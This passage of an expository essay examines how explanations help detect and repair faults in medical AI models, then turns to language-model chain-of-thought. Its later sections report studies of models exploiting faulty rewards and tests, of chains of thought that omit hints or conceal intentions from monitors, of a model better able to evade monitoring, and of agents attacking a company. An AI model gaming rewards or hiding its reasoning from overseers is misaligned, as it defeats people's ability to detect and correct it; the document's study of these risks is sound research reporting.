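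Blattner and colleagues prove a general version of this comparison. Limiting the agent to simple models can be the best policy only if the principal's ideal model is easier to summarise than the disagreement between the two players. In the example, the age-only model has an error of 5 because age alone can't express everything the hospital wants to know. It is still better than a complex model checked on age, which has an error of 16, the part of the disagreement that age can't express. A complex model checked on asthma has no error, so it is better than the age-only model.

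They tested the idea by training a boosted-tree model on the American credit records of over 200,000 borrowers, using more than 500 features. They imagined a regulator who wants similar approval rates for minority and other applicants. With no conditions, the model would approve non-minority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often. A general-purpose explanation reduced the gap to 0.9 points, and one aimed at the features most related to group differences reduced it almost to zero. A simple linear model with a few features narrowed the gap by only 1 point and predicted repayment considerably less well.

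This is good evidence that a regulator who knows what she is worried about needn't insist on simple models. It is weaker evidence about interpretable models in general, because the simple model here was a regression on a handful of features. A GA2M with hundreds of readable terms might have lost much less accuracy. The method also depends on knowing where the conflict is. In the pneumonia example, the hospital had to choose asthma in advance and know the right risk for asthma patients. A targeted explanation can therefore help control a fault only after somebody has found it.

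### What other checks can catch

Explanations take time and money that could go to other ways of finding faults. External validation tests a model on records from another place or period. A subgroup audit compares the model's results for different kinds of patient. In a prospective trial, clinicians work with or without the model, and researchers follow what happens to their patients.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss | What people need first |
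| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading an interpretable model | Effects that contradict medical knowledge | Effects that look plausible but are wrong; factors the model leaves out | An expert with time to read it |
| Post hoc explanation | Reliance on a visible feature | Features that nobody suspects or that are hard to see | Usually a suspicion, and suitable test cases |
| External validation | Shortcuts that fail elsewhere | Faults that all the hospitals share | Records from elsewhere |
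| Subgroup audit | Groups that the model serves badly | Groups that nobody compares; errors in the recorded outcomes | A list of groups and a good measure of the outcome |
| Prospective trial | Harm to the outcomes it measures, including harm from how doctors use the model | Harm to small groups; outcomes that nobody measures | Many patients, and a model safe enough to try |

External validation requires the least insight. The pneumonia network that recognised hospitals did worse in Indiana, and the researchers could see this without knowing why. Blattner and colleagues describe a vendor that tunes a screening tool on its own sample of patients, who differ from the hospital's in age and medical history. The hospital can measure how much the difference matters by testing the tool on its own records.

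An audit has to measure an outcome close to what the hospital really wants. The care-programme software would have passed an audit of costs alone, and the pneumonia models would have passed an audit of recorded deaths by asthma status.

Auditors also have to decide which groups to compare. With 20 yes/no features, there are 40 groups defined by one feature and 760 defined by two. If a good model has a 5% chance of failing each comparison by chance, an auditor who checks all 760 two-feature groups should expect about 38 false alarms. An expert who has read the model, or who knows how the hospital treats its patients, can shorten the list.

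A trial is the only check in the table that measures the results of decisions, so it is the best test of whether explanations themselves do any good. But benefits to most patients can hide harm to a few. For example, a trial might have 2,000 pneumonia patients in each arm, 100 of them with asthma. If using the model prevented 25 deaths among the other patients but caused 10 among those with asthma, the trial would show 15 fewer deaths overall, and the hospital would probably adopt the model.

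*The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making* recommends combining practical explanations with thorough validation in real clinical settings. It also matters which of the two comes first. The pneumonia researchers kept the neural networks out of their planned trial because they had already read the asthma rule. A trial might eventually have revealed the same fault, but only after doctors had sent some asthma patients home.

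## Whether repairing the fault improves performance

Developers have to correct a fault without damaging the rest of the model. A repair usually lowers accuracy on data that contain the same fault and may raise it on data that don't, so its value depends on where people will use the model.

### A shortcut model at two hospitals

In an invented example, a model that relies on a shortcut makes correct predictions for 90% of patients at the hospital that supplied its training data, but only 60% of patients elsewhere. After a repair, its predictions are correct for 85% of patients at that hospital and 82% elsewhere.

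| Share of patients elsewhere | Shortcut model | Repaired model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90% | 85% |
| 10% | 87% | 84.7% |
| 18.5% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| 50% | 75% | 83.5% |
| All | 60% | 82% |

If a share p of the patients are elsewhere, the shortcut model averages 90 − 30p and the repaired one 85 − 3p. The repair raises the average when 27p is more than 5, or p is above about 18.5%. More generally, a repair that loses L points at the original site and gains G points elsewhere raises the average when p is above L / (L + G).

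A critic might suggest using the original model at the home hospital and the repaired one everywhere else. With half the patients in each place, this would average 86%, which is better than either model alone. But somebody would have to notice when conditions at the home hospital change, such as when it buys a new scanner, because the repaired model may then be the better choice there too.

Real repairs can have a much higher break-even point. When Zech and colleagues balanced the pneumonia rates of their two hospitals, their X-ray network's AUC fell by 0.16 at those hospitals and rose by about 0.09 in Indiana. If we treat AUC like accuracy, that change improves overall performance only when more than about 64% of patients are from other hospitals, and the Indiana figure was very uncertain. We can't calculate a break-even point for the asthma edit, because the edit will lower measured accuracy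 on records from any hospital that gives asthma patients intensive care.

### Penalising the wrong reasons

Developers train a neural network by minimising its loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a term that grows when the network relies on features an expert has marked as irrelevant:

loss = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d · ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

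The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where yₙₖ is 1 if case n belongs to class k and 0 if it doesn't, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the network gives that class. The second term is new. Aₙ_d is 1 if the expert has marked feature d as irrelevant for case n, and the derivative next to it measures how much a small change in that feature would change the output. If the expert marks nothing, this term is zero. The last term keeps the network's internal settings, θ, small.

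The weight λ₁ determines how much the reasons count compared with the answers. Developers normally choose such weights by testing on held-back data, but if those data contain the shortcut, the test would favour no penalty at all. Ross and colleagues recommend a λ₁ that makes the first two terms about equally large. If λ₁ is far too high, the network does no better than guessing.

The researchers tested the method on images of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square indicated the digit, but in the test images it was random. Without the penalty, the network correctly classified 99.6% of the training images and 55% of the test images. The penalty raised its test accuracy to about 96%, the level the same network reaches on ordinary digits. This was an easy case for an expert because the researchers had added the squares themselves.

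Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, tested a similar penalty on a shortcut that nobody had planted. In a public collection of skin photographs, about half the benign images show a coloured patch and none of the malignant ones do. The penalty is λ Σᵢ Σ_S |β(xᵢ,S) − target|, where β scores the importance of a whole group of features S. Here S was the patch's pixels, and the target was zero.

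| Training method | AUC, test images without patches | AUC, all test images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No repair | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Penalty from Rieger and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Penalty from Ross and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| No penalty, patched images left out of training | 0.88 | 0.93 |

The newer penalty slightly improved both scores, so this repair did not reduce performance on the original kind of data. The older penalty made the network perform much worse, though memory limits kept Rieger and colleagues from searching widely for suitable settings.

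The benefit of removing the shortcut may be larger than the table suggests, because neither set of test images contains the dangerous case, a malignant lesion with a patch beside it. Both sets also come from the same collection as the training images, so they provide little evidence of how the repaired network would perform at another hospital.

### Editing risk curves by hand

Experts can repair an additive model directly. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a tool that displays the model's curves one at a time. A user selects part of a curve and flattens it, draws a straight line across it, or makes it rise or fall steadily. The tool immediately recalculates accuracy for everyone, for the affected patients or for a subgroup such as women, and it records every edit so that users can undo it.

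Wang's team used the tool on the pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues had published in 2015. The model's risk curve for age fell sharply after 100, as if those patients were 30 years younger. The doctor on the team had no good evidence that patients over 100 were at lower risk, so the team raised their risk to match that of slightly younger patients. The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in the tool. The model now wrongly classed two survivors among them as likely to die, which lowered its accuracy by 0.0004.

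This shows that the edit reduced accuracy very little, but not that it helped anyone. The 5,000 patients were a sample of the training data, and a prediction of high risk counts as an error if the patient survived, even if she survived only because the hospital treated her. One of seven data scientists who tried the tool said that smoothing out small bumps had improved the accuracy of models in use at work, but gave no figures.

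Some edits deliberately accept more errors. In a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, the predicted risk fell at very low blood pressures. Most of those readings were probably mistakes, but the doctor raised the predicted risk anyway, considering a missed case worse than a false alarm. Wang and colleagues say they might do the opposite in prostate cancer screening, where they consider false alarms more dangerous. An overall accuracy score counts both kinds of error equally, so it can't show whether either edit was right.

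### Correcting what the model thinks it has found

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named in advance, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint, and then uses only those predictions to reach a result. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she corrects that prediction and the model recalculates its result. This fixes the result for that patient, but the model will make the same mistake with the next one unless somebody retrains it.

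Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared such models with standard networks at grading arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3 and identifying 200 bird species in photographs. They trained the two stages separately (the second learned from the true concepts), one after the other (the second learned from the predicted concepts), or jointly.

| Model | Knee X-rays, error in grade | Birds, share wrong | Birds on shuffled backgrounds, share wrong |
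| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Concepts, stages trained separately | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |
| Concepts, one stage after the other | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Concepts, trained jointly | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |

The concept models did slightly better on X-rays and worse on ordinary bird photographs. For the last column, the researchers trained new models on pictures in which each species had its own type of background, then changed the backgrounds for the test. All the models did badly, but the standard network did worst. The background was less useful to the concept models in training, because birds of many species share a concept such as black wings. Koh and colleagues warn that other concepts or other changes might not give the same advantage.

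Correcting two of the ten concepts for each knee reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The researchers made these corrections by replacing the predicted values with the ones recorded in the dataset, not by having a radiologist correct them. In a model trained with too little weight on the concepts, such corrections made the results slightly worse.

A concept model loses accuracy if its list of concepts leaves out something that matters, which is another case of incomplete formalisation. Many newer models therefore let extra information from the image bypass the concepts. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found that this restores accuracy on familiar images but makes an expert's corrections to the concepts less useful on unfamiliar ones, even if the only difference is random noise. Misleading information still gets through the bypass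 after the expert has corrected every concept. In a plain concept model, correcting every concept makes the model as accurate on unfamiliar images as on familiar ones. Their design uses less of the extra information when the concept predictions are uncertain, and they report that it does well on both kinds of image.

*Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that corrections for medical images that differ from the training data often require specialist knowledge and don't consistently improve performance. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes experiments in which models still predicted a concept after researchers covered the part of the image that showed it. So a radiologist who sees the label "bone spur" can't be sure that the model based it on the part of the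 image showing the bone.

Correcting one of a model's errors can also make its answer worse. For example, a model might add a score for bone spurs to a score for joint narrowing. If the true scores are 1 and 2 but the model predicts 2 and 1, its total of 3 is right only because the errors cancel. If a doctor then corrects only the bone spur score, the total falls to 2.

Some developers now train models to avoid such harm, but a model with fewer harmful corrections may still benefit less from correction overall. Suppose doctors make 100 corrections to each of two models. For the first model, 40 corrections improve the diagnosis and 10 make it worse, a net gain of 30. For the second, 15 improve it and 4 make it worse, a net gain of 11. A hospital that chose the model with fewer harmful corrections would pick the second.

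*When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in three collections of breast ultrasound images. The researchers trained some models to do well on average over the possible corrections and others to do well in the worst case. When both types started from the same prediction, worst-case training reduced harm but lost more useful gain in all 21 comparisons. When training left out one or two of the collections, the disadvantage was always greater on the omitted collections than on the included ones, though in one case only barely.

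Without corrections, the worst-case models were slightly more accurate on collections they had trained on, with AUCs of 0.975, 0.885 and 0.728, compared with 0.965, 0.869 and 0.714. A hospital that checked only uncorrected accuracy and harm could therefore choose the worst-case models on both measures, even though they benefit less from a radiologist's corrections.

Building a concept model may not reveal a shortcut either. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes concept models that learn to imitate an existing black-box model, and warns that they may copy its shortcuts instead of exposing them.

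### Repairs that remove something true

Ross and colleagues also showed that penalising a valid pattern can reduce accuracy. They made small coloured images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the four corners and one about three pixels at the top. Both rules were always right, and the network normally learned the one about the corners. When the researchers penalised it for using the corners, accuracy was lower unless the network had enough training images to learn the other rule. When they instead guided it towards the corners, it reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 without guidance.

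In that experiment, more data could make up for the mistaken penalty because a second rule was available. But a medical dataset may contain no substitute for the pattern an expert removes.

The sepsis team nearly made such a mistake. Above the normal breathing rate, the risk curve went up and down, although the doctor expected it only to rise. A straight line would have removed the fluctuations, but also a long flat stretch between 8 and 28 breaths a minute above normal. Children with asthma or bronchiolitis often breathe at those rates without having sepsis, so the flat stretch probably carried real information. The team instead used a method that stopped the curve from falling while changing it as little as possible.

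Users sometimes change a pattern they believe is true. In the study with data scientists, a loan model gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt. Five of the seven participants said this made sense, since such people may have little experience of repaying loans. Two of the five raised the scores anyway. One didn't want to punish people for having no debt, which is a judgement about what the lender should value. The other wanted a simpler curve and expected features such as the number of accounts to account for inexperience. But an additive model fits its curves together, so the lower scores were roughly the effect that remained after the model had adjusted for its other features.

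Hiding a suspicious feature from a model can also do little to repair it. Rieger and colleagues trained networks to predict whether American defendants would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the ordinary network wrongly classed 47% of Black defendants and 22% of White defendants as high-risk. For a network without access to race, the figures were 44% and 23%. For one trained with a penalty that encouraged it to take race into account, they were 39% and 20%, with about the same overall accuracy. The law may not allow that repair, but the experiment shows that removing a feature doesn't remove the differences associated with it.

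Before deleting a surprising pattern, a team can look for signs of where it came from.

| Check | Suggests an artefact | Suggests a real finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count the patients behind the pattern | There are few, and the pattern changes when the team refits the model on random samples | There are many, and the pattern is stable |
| Ask how staff recorded the feature | Impossible values, or a code that means "not measured" | Reliable measurements |
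| Compare treatment on both sides of the change | Care changes where the risk does | Patients received similar care |
| Test where doctors work differently | The pattern disappears | The pattern remains |

Small samples can easily produce misleading dips in a curve. If 28 patients each have a 20% risk of dying, the expected number of deaths is 5.6, but there is a 6% chance of two or fewer. Someone who looks through dozens of curves should expect to find several such dips.

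A pattern can also be real but unsafe to use. In the pneumonia data, a value of zero for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, usually meant that nobody had ordered the test. The model predicted a lower risk for those patients. Caruana and colleagues think this is because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy. The prediction is sound as long as doctors keep choosing whom to test in this way. If the hospital tested everyone, the model would lose that information.

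If the checks don't settle the matter, the team has to decide which mistake would be worse. Wang's team raised the predicted risk for patients over 100 on these grounds, though it accepted that people who live that long might recover unusually well.

### Changing the target or the data

Penalties, edited curves and corrected concepts all leave the target unchanged, so if the target is wrong, people can work on these repairs for a long time without reaching the cause. The care-programme software that predicted medical costs had this fault. An expert adjusting a cost model curve by curve would have been trying to approximate patients' chronic conditions, which the hospital already had in its records. In the earlier notation, a new target moves U, the stated objective, closer to V, the intended one.

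Changing the data can also be simpler than changing the training method. On the skin photographs, leaving out the images with patches worked almost as well as the best penalty. The developers had to know about the patches either way, so this result casts doubt on the need for penalties but not on the value of finding the fault. Adding photographs of malignant lesions with patches beside them would help more, because it would break the link between patches and benign lesions and let developers test whether a patch makes the model miss a malignant lesion.

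More detailed labels are another kind of new data. On the knee X-rays, a concept model needed only about a quarter of the images to match the standard network, because radiologists had also recorded ten concepts for each knee. Such labels take a lot of skilled work. For the breast ultrasound images, two specialists independently described six features of every image, and a third, with 16 years of experience, settled each disagreement.

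## Language models that must show their reasons

Unlike a heatmap, a chain of thought is part of the computation that produces the answer. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, write the process as two draws:

c ~ π(c | q), then o ~ π(o | c, q)

Given a question q, the model π draws a reasoning text c at random, according to the probabilities it assigns to possible texts. It then draws the output o in the same way, given both q and c.

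Suppose a child who weighs 24 kg needs 15 mg of a drug per kilogram each day, split into three doses. A model that answers directly has to produce "120 mg" without writing any intermediate steps. A model that writes out its steps can first write 24 × 15 = 360, then use that result when it divides by three. If it writes 340 by mistake, the dose will probably be wrong too.

Writing out the steps can therefore raise or lower a model's accuracy. The steps can also show people how the model reached its answer, but only to the extent that the answer depends on them.

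### Where written steps raise accuracy

Researchers showed in 2022 that language models solve more problems if they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and that the instruction "Let's think step by step" is often enough to make them do so. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (*To CoT or not to CoT?*, 2024) searched the papers from three conferences to find out which problems benefit. They found 110 papers that compared chain of thought with direct answers, in 1,218 experiments.

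Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, models scored 56.8 with it and 56.1 without it. Sprague's team doesn't count that difference as a success, because writing out steps uses more computing than answering directly, and a fair comparison would give both methods the same amount. The team's own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects, as much as 95% of the gain came from cases where the question or the model's output contained an equals sign.

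Solving such a problem means setting up the calculation and then carrying it out. Written steps helped models mainly with carrying it out, and models did better still when they only set up the problem and a separate program solved it. For the child's dose, the best system might be a language model that writes "24 × 15 / 3" and sends it to a calculator. A pharmacist could check that formula quickly and would know that the answer came from it.

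These results come from models that were prompted to write out their steps. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, and have reported further gains, mostly in mathematics and coding.

### Where written steps lower it

Most tasks a hospital might give a language model to do with its records involve little calculation. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) gave 95 models 87 tasks based on real clinical text in nine languages. The tasks included classifying a patient's disease and extracting the details of an event from the notes. Each model did every task twice, once told to return only the answer and once told to reason step by step first.

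Chain of thought lowered the average score of 82 of the 95 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 1.6 points, DeepSeek-R1 lost 2.1 and GPT-4o lost 3.5, while weaker models generally lost more. The other 13 models gained at most 2.2 points, and ten of them gained less than one. The researchers reworded the instructions, repeated the test on four models and got similar results.

They also sorted the cases by the length of the reasoning. GPT-4o's loss grew from roughly 5 points for the shortest reasoning to 15 for the longest. Case difficulty can't be the whole explanation, even though harder cases tend to produce longer reasoning, because the loss was measured against the same model's direct answers to the same cases. The loss was smaller when the reasoning covered more of the medical concepts in the patient's record. Plausibly, a task such as finding a diagnosis in a note needs no intermediate steps,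 so each extra sentence mainly gives the model another chance to add something that isn't in the note.

The size of the loss is less certain than its direction. For one analysis, Wu and colleagues kept only models that gave valid answers more than 90% of the time with chain of thought, so some of the excluded models may have lost points for answers in the wrong format. They scored summaries and free-text answers by how many words and phrases matched a reference text, which can penalise a good answer that is worded differently. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, so it may have reasoned first even when told to return only the answer. More capable models also lost less, so the leading models of 2026 may lose little or nothing. A hospital could check this by running its own tasks with and without chain of thought.

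### Solutions that people can check

Reasoning can help a model reach the right answer and still be hard to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was right became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

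The researchers then trained for solutions that are easy to check, in repeated rounds:

1. A much smaller model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. The larger model, with an instruction to be helpful, earns a reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier.
3. The same model, with an instruction to be sneaky, earns a reward for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.
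4. A new verifier trains on these solutions as well, and the cycle starts again.

The helpful solutions ended up as easy for people to check as the model's original ones, and considerably more accurate. But they were less accurate than solutions from the model trained only for correct answers, a difference known as the legibility tax. The method worked when training the verifier took about a thousandth of the computing used to train the larger model. When the two models were the same size, the solutions were accurate but hard to read.

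Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two accuracies in that experiment at about 60% and 80%. Twenty extra errors in every 100 problems is a high price, but how much it matters depends on what people do with the solutions. Suppose a checker never rejects a correct solution. She catches 5 of the accurate model's 20 errors because its solutions are hard to follow, so 15 get past her. If she catches 36 of the readable model's 40 errors, only 4 get past her, but somebody has to solve 36 problems again. The readable model is the better choice if an undetected error does far more harm than a delay. (The catch rates are invented.)

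Kim and Lee try to avoid the loss of accuracy by splitting the work between two models. A solver, trained only to be correct, produces an answer, and a translator then writes a checkable solution that has to end in the same answer. In their test on 1,024 problems, the solver was right about 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions about 56.9%, while their version of the original method reached 22.3%. They used small, old models and did not have anyone check whether the translations were easier to read. They also note that the original method made the model write its proof without any private reasoning beforehand, which could explain much of the lost accuracy.

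The translated solution is a post hoc explanation, which is why producing it barely reduces accuracy. It doesn't describe how the solver reached its answer, and if the solver was wrong, the translator has to produce a justification for the wrong answer. In mathematics that may not matter much, because a reader who can follow every step of a proof knows that the result is right, however it was produced. Kirchner and colleagues likewise distinguish legibility, which lets people verify a solution, from explanations of how a model reasoned. A prediction that a patient will die within 30 days can't be proved this way. A translator could write a convincing justification for it, and a doctor could find nothing wrong with any sentence and still not know whether the prediction was sound.

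### Models with most of their connections removed

A developer can also try to make the network itself readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, with most weights fixed at zero. A weight of zero means that two parts of the network are not connected. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero.

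The models learned to continue computer code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of the network as they could while still reaching a set level of performance, then counted the remaining connections. These remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in an ordinary one that predicted code equally well.

In one task, the model has to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has nine connections in total. One neuron detects quotation marks, another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, and a later stage copies the second neuron's value to the point where the quotation ends.

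The researchers found a fault by reading another circuit. To compute how many brackets close a list, one model averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far, so a long list dilutes the signal. They predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistakes, much as the pneumonia networks had probably learned the asthma rule.

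For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made the models easier to read but less capable. Making the models larger improved this trade-off, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the leading ones, and keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult.

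Readable language models currently fall far short of the best ones, at least if "readable" means that a person can follow the network's own workings. It is doubtful that the same is true of models that use tables of patient data. Researchers have so far made more of the network readable, but they have not made readable networks more efficient. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a follow-up from 2026, reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

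Gao and colleagues also tried linking a small sparse model to an ordinary one, so that they could find a feature in the more readable sparse model and change the matching feature in the ordinary one. This would let a developer keep the capable ordinary model and use the sparse one for inspection, but the researchers tested the method only on very simple tasks.

### When the training reward is wrong

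Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its attempts at tasks and making high-scoring outputs more likely. The score, called the reward, is the stated objective, and it can be as incomplete as any target in medicine. If a coding task's tests check only a few cases, a program can pass them all without solving the problem. Yan and Hewitt cite 2025 work by Baker and colleagues on models that exploited flawed tests, and on whether another model could detect the exploitation from the chain of thought.

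Defenders of explanation requirements have a very strong example in a language model trained, like the care-programme software, to predict costs instead of health. It might write "this patient will be expensive next year", and a nurse who read that would know at once what was wrong. She wouldn't have to work out what the developers had left out, because she could read what they had used instead.

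Yan and Hewitt tested how often the reasoning is that candid. They trained three models on three tasks, once with a reward that matched the task and once with one that contradicted it. A second language model, the monitor, then judged whether the trained model was pursuing a different aim. The monitor read the task and the reasoning but not the output. The table gives the range across the three models trained on the contradictory reward.

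| Task in the prompt | What the faulty reward favoured | Outputs that served the faulty reward | Monitor's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% | 0.08–0.31 |
| Compare two responses that people liked equally | Preferring the response from Google's Gemini | 93–100% | 0.01–0.04 |
| Solve a coding problem | Passing some tests but not all | 59–67% | 0.00–0.27 |

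The monitor scores 1 if it flags every output that the faulty reward caused and nothing else. The score is roughly the share of those outputs that it flags multiplied by the share of other outputs that it leaves alone, so a monitor that flags 30% of the first group and leaves alone 90% of the second scores about 0.27.

On average, the monitor flagged only 18% of the outputs that served the faulty reward, even though nobody had trained these models to make their reasoning look innocent. Some answers were three times as long as the limit, although the reasoning before them was mostly about staying within it. Yan and Hewitt explain that models reason about what is in the prompt, and the prompt described the task, not the reward.

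The faults were artificial, and more extreme than most real ones. The coding reward here favored errors, whereas a poor set of tests usually just misses them. The results show that a wrong objective can leave little trace in the reasoning, but not how often that happens in practice.

Yan and Hewitt also found a way to make the reasoning more informative. They collected high-reward and low-reward outputs from the training run and had a language model guess what the reward favoured. They then added the best guess to the prompt during further training. The monitor's scores rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure, and the reasoning began to include sentences such as "We need to produce buggy solution".

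But a developer who read the guess itself might not need the chain of thought. If the guess was that the reward favoured programs that fail a test, she could correct the reward straight away.

### Why training on the explanation can spoil it

A developer may be tempted to penalise reasoning in which a model mentions that it is exploiting the tests. Davies and Bearman (2026) warn in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that this gives the model an incentive to hide its intentions instead of changing its behaviour. An invented example shows why the developer might not notice.

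| Out of 100 attempts | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploit the tests | 20 | 12 |
| Exploit the tests and mention it | 15 | 2 |
| Exploit the tests without mentioning it | 5 | 10 |

Twelve cases remain, and the number the developer can't see has doubled to 10. She concludes that the problem is nearly solved because the number of visible cases has fallen from 15 to 2. Any change that removed the mention avoided the penalty, including leaving the mention out while the problem remained.

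The penalty for relying on coloured patches in skin photographs applied to how strongly the patches affected the output, whereas a penalty on a written explanation applies only to its wording. Once that wording counts towards the score, it becomes part of the stated objective, and people can no longer use the explanation as an independent check on whether the objective is right.

That doesn't make all training on explanations harmful. Kirchner and colleagues rewarded solutions for being convincing, but they also knew the correct answer to every problem and trained the verifier on deliberately misleading solutions. Even so, the misleading solutions contained subtler errors in later rounds, and in a pilot study that the researchers call potentially flawed, people became worse at spotting those errors. In medicine the correct answer is often unknown during training, so rewarding convincing reasons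 would be riskier.

### Whether the text mentions what influenced the answer

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. It is monitorable if an observer can use it to tell whether the model is doing something harmful. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats these as separate properties. A chain of thought can omit much of the model's reasoning and still reveal a harmful plan. Faithfulness matters more to a doctor who wants to know why a model recommends a drug.

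Researchers often use hints to test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a line such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the model switches to A, the hint presumably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. Anthropic reported in 2025 that reasoning models often leave it out.

Later measurements depend heavily on how the counting is done. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of openly available reasoning models, a language model judged that 69.7% of the texts acknowledged the hint, while a different automatic method gave a figure of 82.6%. The results differed most for hints that appeal to authority or flatter the user, and a 13-point difference between methods is large enough to hide real differences between models.

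Which text people see also matters, because reasoning models produce a chain of thought and then a separate answer with its own short explanation. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 openly available models had followed a misleading hint. Neither text mentioned the hint in 11.8% of cases. The answer left it out in more than half of all cases, and in most of those the chain of thought acknowledged it. Only the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 94.7% of cases for one model and 19.6% for another.

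A doctor or patient who sees only the model's final answer may get a much less complete account than the developer could. Under European law, an explanation should describe what the system actually did, and the final answer is unlikely to do that.

Hint tests cover only influences that researchers have planted. They can't show whether a model mentions a patient's race or postcode when one of these affects its advice, although a hospital could change that detail and compare the answers. The tests also provide no evidence about a model that ignores the hint, because there is no influence for it to disclose.

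### Models that depend less on written reasoning

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI says that the evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

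Better behaviour doesn't necessarily make up for less informative reasoning. In an invented example, an older model does something harmful in 10 of every 1,000 tasks, and a monitor catches 80% of these cases, so it misses 2. A newer model does something harmful in only 5 of every 1,000 tasks, but the monitor catches 50% of these cases, so it misses 2.5. More harm goes undetected even though the newer model misbehaves half as often.

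Other developers report similar difficulties. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models, and Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning remains legible. They also cite OpenAI's finding that Astra can complete far more tasks without any chain of thought than earlier models could.

One possible reason is a change in design. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, which can do more of its reasoning internally before it writes anything. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read their models' reasoning.

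If a model can reach its answer without writing anything down, requiring it to write out its reasons will barely lower its accuracy, but those reasons may be only a post hoc explanation. Comparing its accuracy with and without written reasoning gives some indication of whether it relies on the text. If a model solves 90% of a hospital's cases with its reasoning and 89% without it, most of its answers probably don't depend on the text. If it solves only 60% without it, many of its correct answers depend on the text, which is then more likely to be worth reading.

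Readable reasoning can have large benefits. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI said that its system for monitoring chains of thought would probably have caught the agents if it had been running. Davies and Bearman suggest measuring this benefit by comparing a monitor given a model's reasoning with one given only its actions.

They think most leading developers want to keep reasoning monitorable, but that each may hesitate to make the sacrifices this requires without knowing that its competitors will do the same. They therefore want all developers to publish five indicators, including how faithful the reasoning is and how much harmful behaviour monitors miss. Between them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have reported all five, but none of them has done so alone. Publishing such figures may not be enough, since OpenAI disclosed Astra's lower monitorability,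 drew considerable criticism for it, and released the model anyway.
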